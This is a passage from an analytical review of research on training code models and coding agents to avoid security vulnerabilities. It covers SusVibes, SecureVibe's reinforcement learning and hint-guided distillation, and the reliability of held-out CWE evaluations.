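Ordinary fine-tuning, which trained the models to reproduce the repaired functions, raised the count from 30 to 58 on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 37 to 56 on the 3B model. Training a model to imitate secure code can therefore make it write more vulnerabilities from held-out classes. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model memorised particular fixes. Memorisation would explain why the models didn't improve on new classes, but not why they got worse.

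A change in how much the models wrote could explain it. The same fine-tuning raised the 7B model's HumanEval score from 51.6% to 73.3% and the 3B model's from 49.8% to 61.2%. The fine-tuned models probably became better at writing complete programs, which have more places for a flaw than fragments do. On CodeLlama, fine-tuning lowered both the HumanEval score and the number of vulnerabilities.

Chen and colleagues did not adjust the vulnerability counts for how many programs worked, and they ran no functional tests on the C and C++ programs. If the original 7B model wrote 60 working programs and the fine-tuned one wrote 120, a rise from 30 to 58 vulnerabilities would mean that working code was no less secure than before. Tree-like Self-Play left the 7B model's HumanEval score at 55.0%, close to the original score, so part of its advantage over fine-tuning may come from changing the model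 less.

Another set of results is hard to explain by memorisation, though it is unclear which test produced it. The paper gives the same CodeLlama counts (115 for the original model, 103 after plain self-play and 94 after Tree-like Self-Play) for its main C/C++ test and for a separate test in Python, JavaScript, Go and Ruby, so at least one set must be wrong. In the same table, ordinary fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's count from 106 to 140. If these figures come from the main test, whose classes were presumably in the training data, memorised fixes should have lowered the count.

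### Rebuilding a feature in a real project

SecureVibe's held-out tests avoid the problem of unadjusted counts, because every program has to pass functional tests as well as security tests. One uses SusVibes, a benchmark built from past security fixes in 100 open-source Python projects (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*). For each fix, Zhao and colleagues use the version of the project just before it. One AI agent deletes the flawed feature, and another writes a request for it that doesn't mention security. The agent under test must then write the feature again. The project's own tests check whether it works, and the tests that developers added with the fix check whether the old flaw has returned. Zhao and colleagues rewrote any security test that accepted only one implementation.

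A typical CWEval solution has about ten lines, while the reference solutions for the 186 SusVibes tasks change 175 lines on average, in projects that average 236,000 lines. A vulnerability may also depend on code that the request doesn't mention. One task is to write the function in the Django web framework that checks a user's password. A version that returns immediately when an account has no usable password works correctly, but an attacker can use the difference in response time to work out which usernames exist. The secure version runs a dummy check so that the response takes about as long as it would for an account with a usable password.

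Knowing the weakness class seems to help an agent in a large project less than it helped with the short programs in the BRACE experiments. When Zhao and colleagues told an agent running Claude 4 Sonnet which class to avoid, its secure-and-functional rate rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. The measures differ, but a smaller benefit is plausible because the agent also has to work out where the weakness could arise and what an attacker would do.

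Changes across several files are harder still. The same agent, without the class name, produced secure, working code for 20 of the 130 tasks whose reference solution edits one file. It did so for only one of the 23 two-file tasks and one of the 33 tasks involving more files, partly because far fewer of its solutions to these tasks worked.

### How SecureVibe trains an agent

In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) train Qwen 3.5 35B as a coding agent, which can read a project, edit its files and run commands. They first compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on SusVibes, where Qwen was much less likely to plan for the hidden security risk or test for it. General caution was not enough, since among GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions, the correlation with passing the security tests was 0.47 for security controls aimed at the actual flaw but −0.12 for security controls of any kind.

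Their training tasks come from two collections. PatchEval-Gen, built the same way as SusVibes, has 200 feature requests in real projects and covers 39 vulnerability classes. AutoBaxBench has 560 tasks, each requiring a complete web back end, and covers nine classes.

In the supervised stage, the model imitates successful work by MiniMax M2.7, a larger model. The 1,648 examples cover four kinds of task:

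| Task | Examples | Condition for keeping an example |
|---|---|---|
| Write a feature from an ordinary request | 505 | The code works and is secure |
| Write a feature with the likely weakness named | 938 | The code works and is secure |
| Write a security test | 110 | The test separates the vulnerable version from the repaired one |
| Identify the relevant weakness classes | 95 | The answer matches the known class |

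The team also trained the model only to imitate secure solutions, and the results are stronger evidence than the self-play study that imitation can harm security. On 100 other PatchEval-Gen tasks, this training raised the functional rate from 58.3% to 62.0% but lowered the secure-and-functional rate from 13.3% to 9.3%. The share of functional solutions that were also secure therefore fell from 23% to 15%. These tasks were not limited to held-out classes. The harm was also not universal, since the same training raised the secure-and-functional rate on AutoBaxBench by more than nine points.

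After the supervised stage, SecureVibe continues in one of two ways. In the reinforcement learning variant, the agent attempts each task several times. An attempt earns 1 if it works and is secure, 0.5 if it works but is insecure, and −0.5 if it fails the functional tests, with lower scores for missing or unusable code. Training then compares each reward r with the others for the same task:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

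Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the secure attempt has an A of 1.73 and the insecure ones have −0.58, so training makes the secure attempt more likely. If the rewards are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, training makes the working but insecure attempts more likely, because they are the best of the four. The method therefore needs frequent secure attempts. About 30% of attempts on AutoBaxBench were secure and functional, compared with 15% on PatchEval-Gen.

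Hint-guided distillation can still teach security when secure attempts are rare. The agent attempts a task from the ordinary request x. The same model then reads the attempt again with a detailed security hint h, and training moves the agent's probabilities towards those the model gives with the hint:

L = Σ D( P(· | x, h, y_<t) ‖ P(· | x, y_<t) )

D measures the difference between the two distributions at each token. Suppose the agent is about to open an uploaded file, and the next token could begin a check on the file's path. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.1 without the hint and 0.6 with it, training raises the 0.1 towards 0.6. Eventually, the agent should write the check without the hint.

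GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the hints after seeing each task's security tests. As in SusVibes, hints that gave only the weakness class barely helped, so the team used hints with specific attack inputs and the correct response to them. The hint-guided variant also uses the rewards from the reinforcement learning variant, so comparing the two shows only the effect of adding hints to those rewards.

### Results on held-out identifiers

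For the held-out tests, Wang, Peng and colleagues selected tasks with at least one CWE number absent from both training collections. SusVibes has 78 such tasks, covering 48 held-out CWE numbers, and seven of these tasks also involve a trained class. BaxBench has 140 such tasks, covering log injection (CWE-117), uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400) and dangerous file uploads (CWE-434). The conditional rates below come from dividing the two published rates.

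| Test and model | Functional rate | Secure-and-functional rate | Conditional security rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, original model | 20.5% | 7.7% | 38% |
| SusVibes, supervised stage | 30.8% | 12.8% | 42% |
| SusVibes, reinforcement learning | 33.3% | 15.4% | 46% |
| SusVibes, hint-guided | 38.5% | 19.2% | 50% |
| BaxBench, original model | 31.4% | 10.7% | 34% |
| BaxBench, supervised stage | 33.6% | 13.6% | 40% |
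| BaxBench, reinforcement learning | 39.3% | 17.9% | 45% |
| BaxBench, hint-guided | 40.0% | 13.6% | 34% |

The hint-guided variant transferred best on SusVibes (a gain of 11.5 points), and reinforcement learning transferred best on BaxBench (7.1 points). This fits the training collections, since PatchEval-Gen, which resembles SusVibes, yielded few secure attempts to learn from, while AutoBaxBench, which resembles BaxBench, yielded more.

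On SusVibes, the number of secure, working solutions rose from 6 to 15. The published p-value of 0.0117 matches an exact paired test in which ten tasks improved and one got worse. That is fairly strong evidence for a single comparison, but this is the largest gain among the table's six comparisons with the original model. Every score corresponds to a whole number of tasks, which suggests that the results come from one run of each model.

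Splitting that gain as before gives 6.7 points from functionality and 4.8 from security. SecureVibe also raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a general test of software engineering, by up to 4.1 points, so some of the functional gain probably reflects better programming overall. The number of working but insecure solutions to the 78 SusVibes tasks also rose, from 10 to 15.

The breakdown of gains on BaxBench favours reinforcement learning more clearly. Better security accounted for 4.5 points of its 7.1-point gain, and the number of working but insecure programs hardly changed. The hint-guided variant wrote 12 more working programs than the original model, but only four more that were also secure. All of its 2.9-point gain came from functionality.

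### New identifiers with trained relatives

The BaxBench test has a serious weakness, because each program faces attacks from several classes. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler et al., 2025) counts a program as secure only if every attack fails. The 140 tasks are ten applications, each written in 14 web frameworks, and all ten also test at least one trained class. For example, an application that extracts text from zip files must withstand resource exhaustion, which is held out, as well as path traversal and badly handled errors, both trained classes. If the original program already limited its use of resources and SecureVibe taught the model only to block path traversal, the held-out score would still rise.

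The team's own analysis supports this possibility. Across BaxBench as a whole, reinforcement learning gained more than the hint-guided variant did on error handling, code injection, cross-site scripting, SQL injection and access control, all of which were classes covered in training.

Two of the three held-out classes may also resemble classes in the training data. Wang, Peng and colleagues attribute the hint-guided variant's improvement on file uploads to the similarity between CWE-434 and path traversal, a trained class. Log injection resembles the trained injection classes, and Vero and colleagues found that a security reminder was enough to make models write almost only secure versions of BaxBench's logging application. Neither training collection has any tasks on the third class, resource consumption, which eight of the ten applications test. A separate pass rate for resource consumption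 attacks would be much more informative than the combined score.

Most SusVibes tasks test only one class, so a gain there is much more likely to involve the held-out weakness. But a held-out CWE can still be closely related to one in the training data. SusVibes includes CWE-23 and CWE-29, two narrower forms of path traversal, and CWE-80, a basic form of cross-site scripting. Any of these that PatchEval-Gen lacks would count as held out, even though the model had trained on the broader class. Wang, Peng and colleagues don't list the 48 CWE numbers, so it is unclear how many are closely related to trained ones.

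The SusVibes results are stronger evidence than the self-play counts because the code had to work and was checked by developers' tests instead of a language model. They show that training can improve an agent's security on unseen CWE numbers, in projects much larger than a single function. They can't show that the agent learned to prevent unrelated kinds of weakness, which SecPI's split by family was designed to test. Wang, Peng and colleagues could run a similar test on their existing outputs by separately reporting scores for the 23 of 78 SusVibes tasks that involve resource exhaustion.
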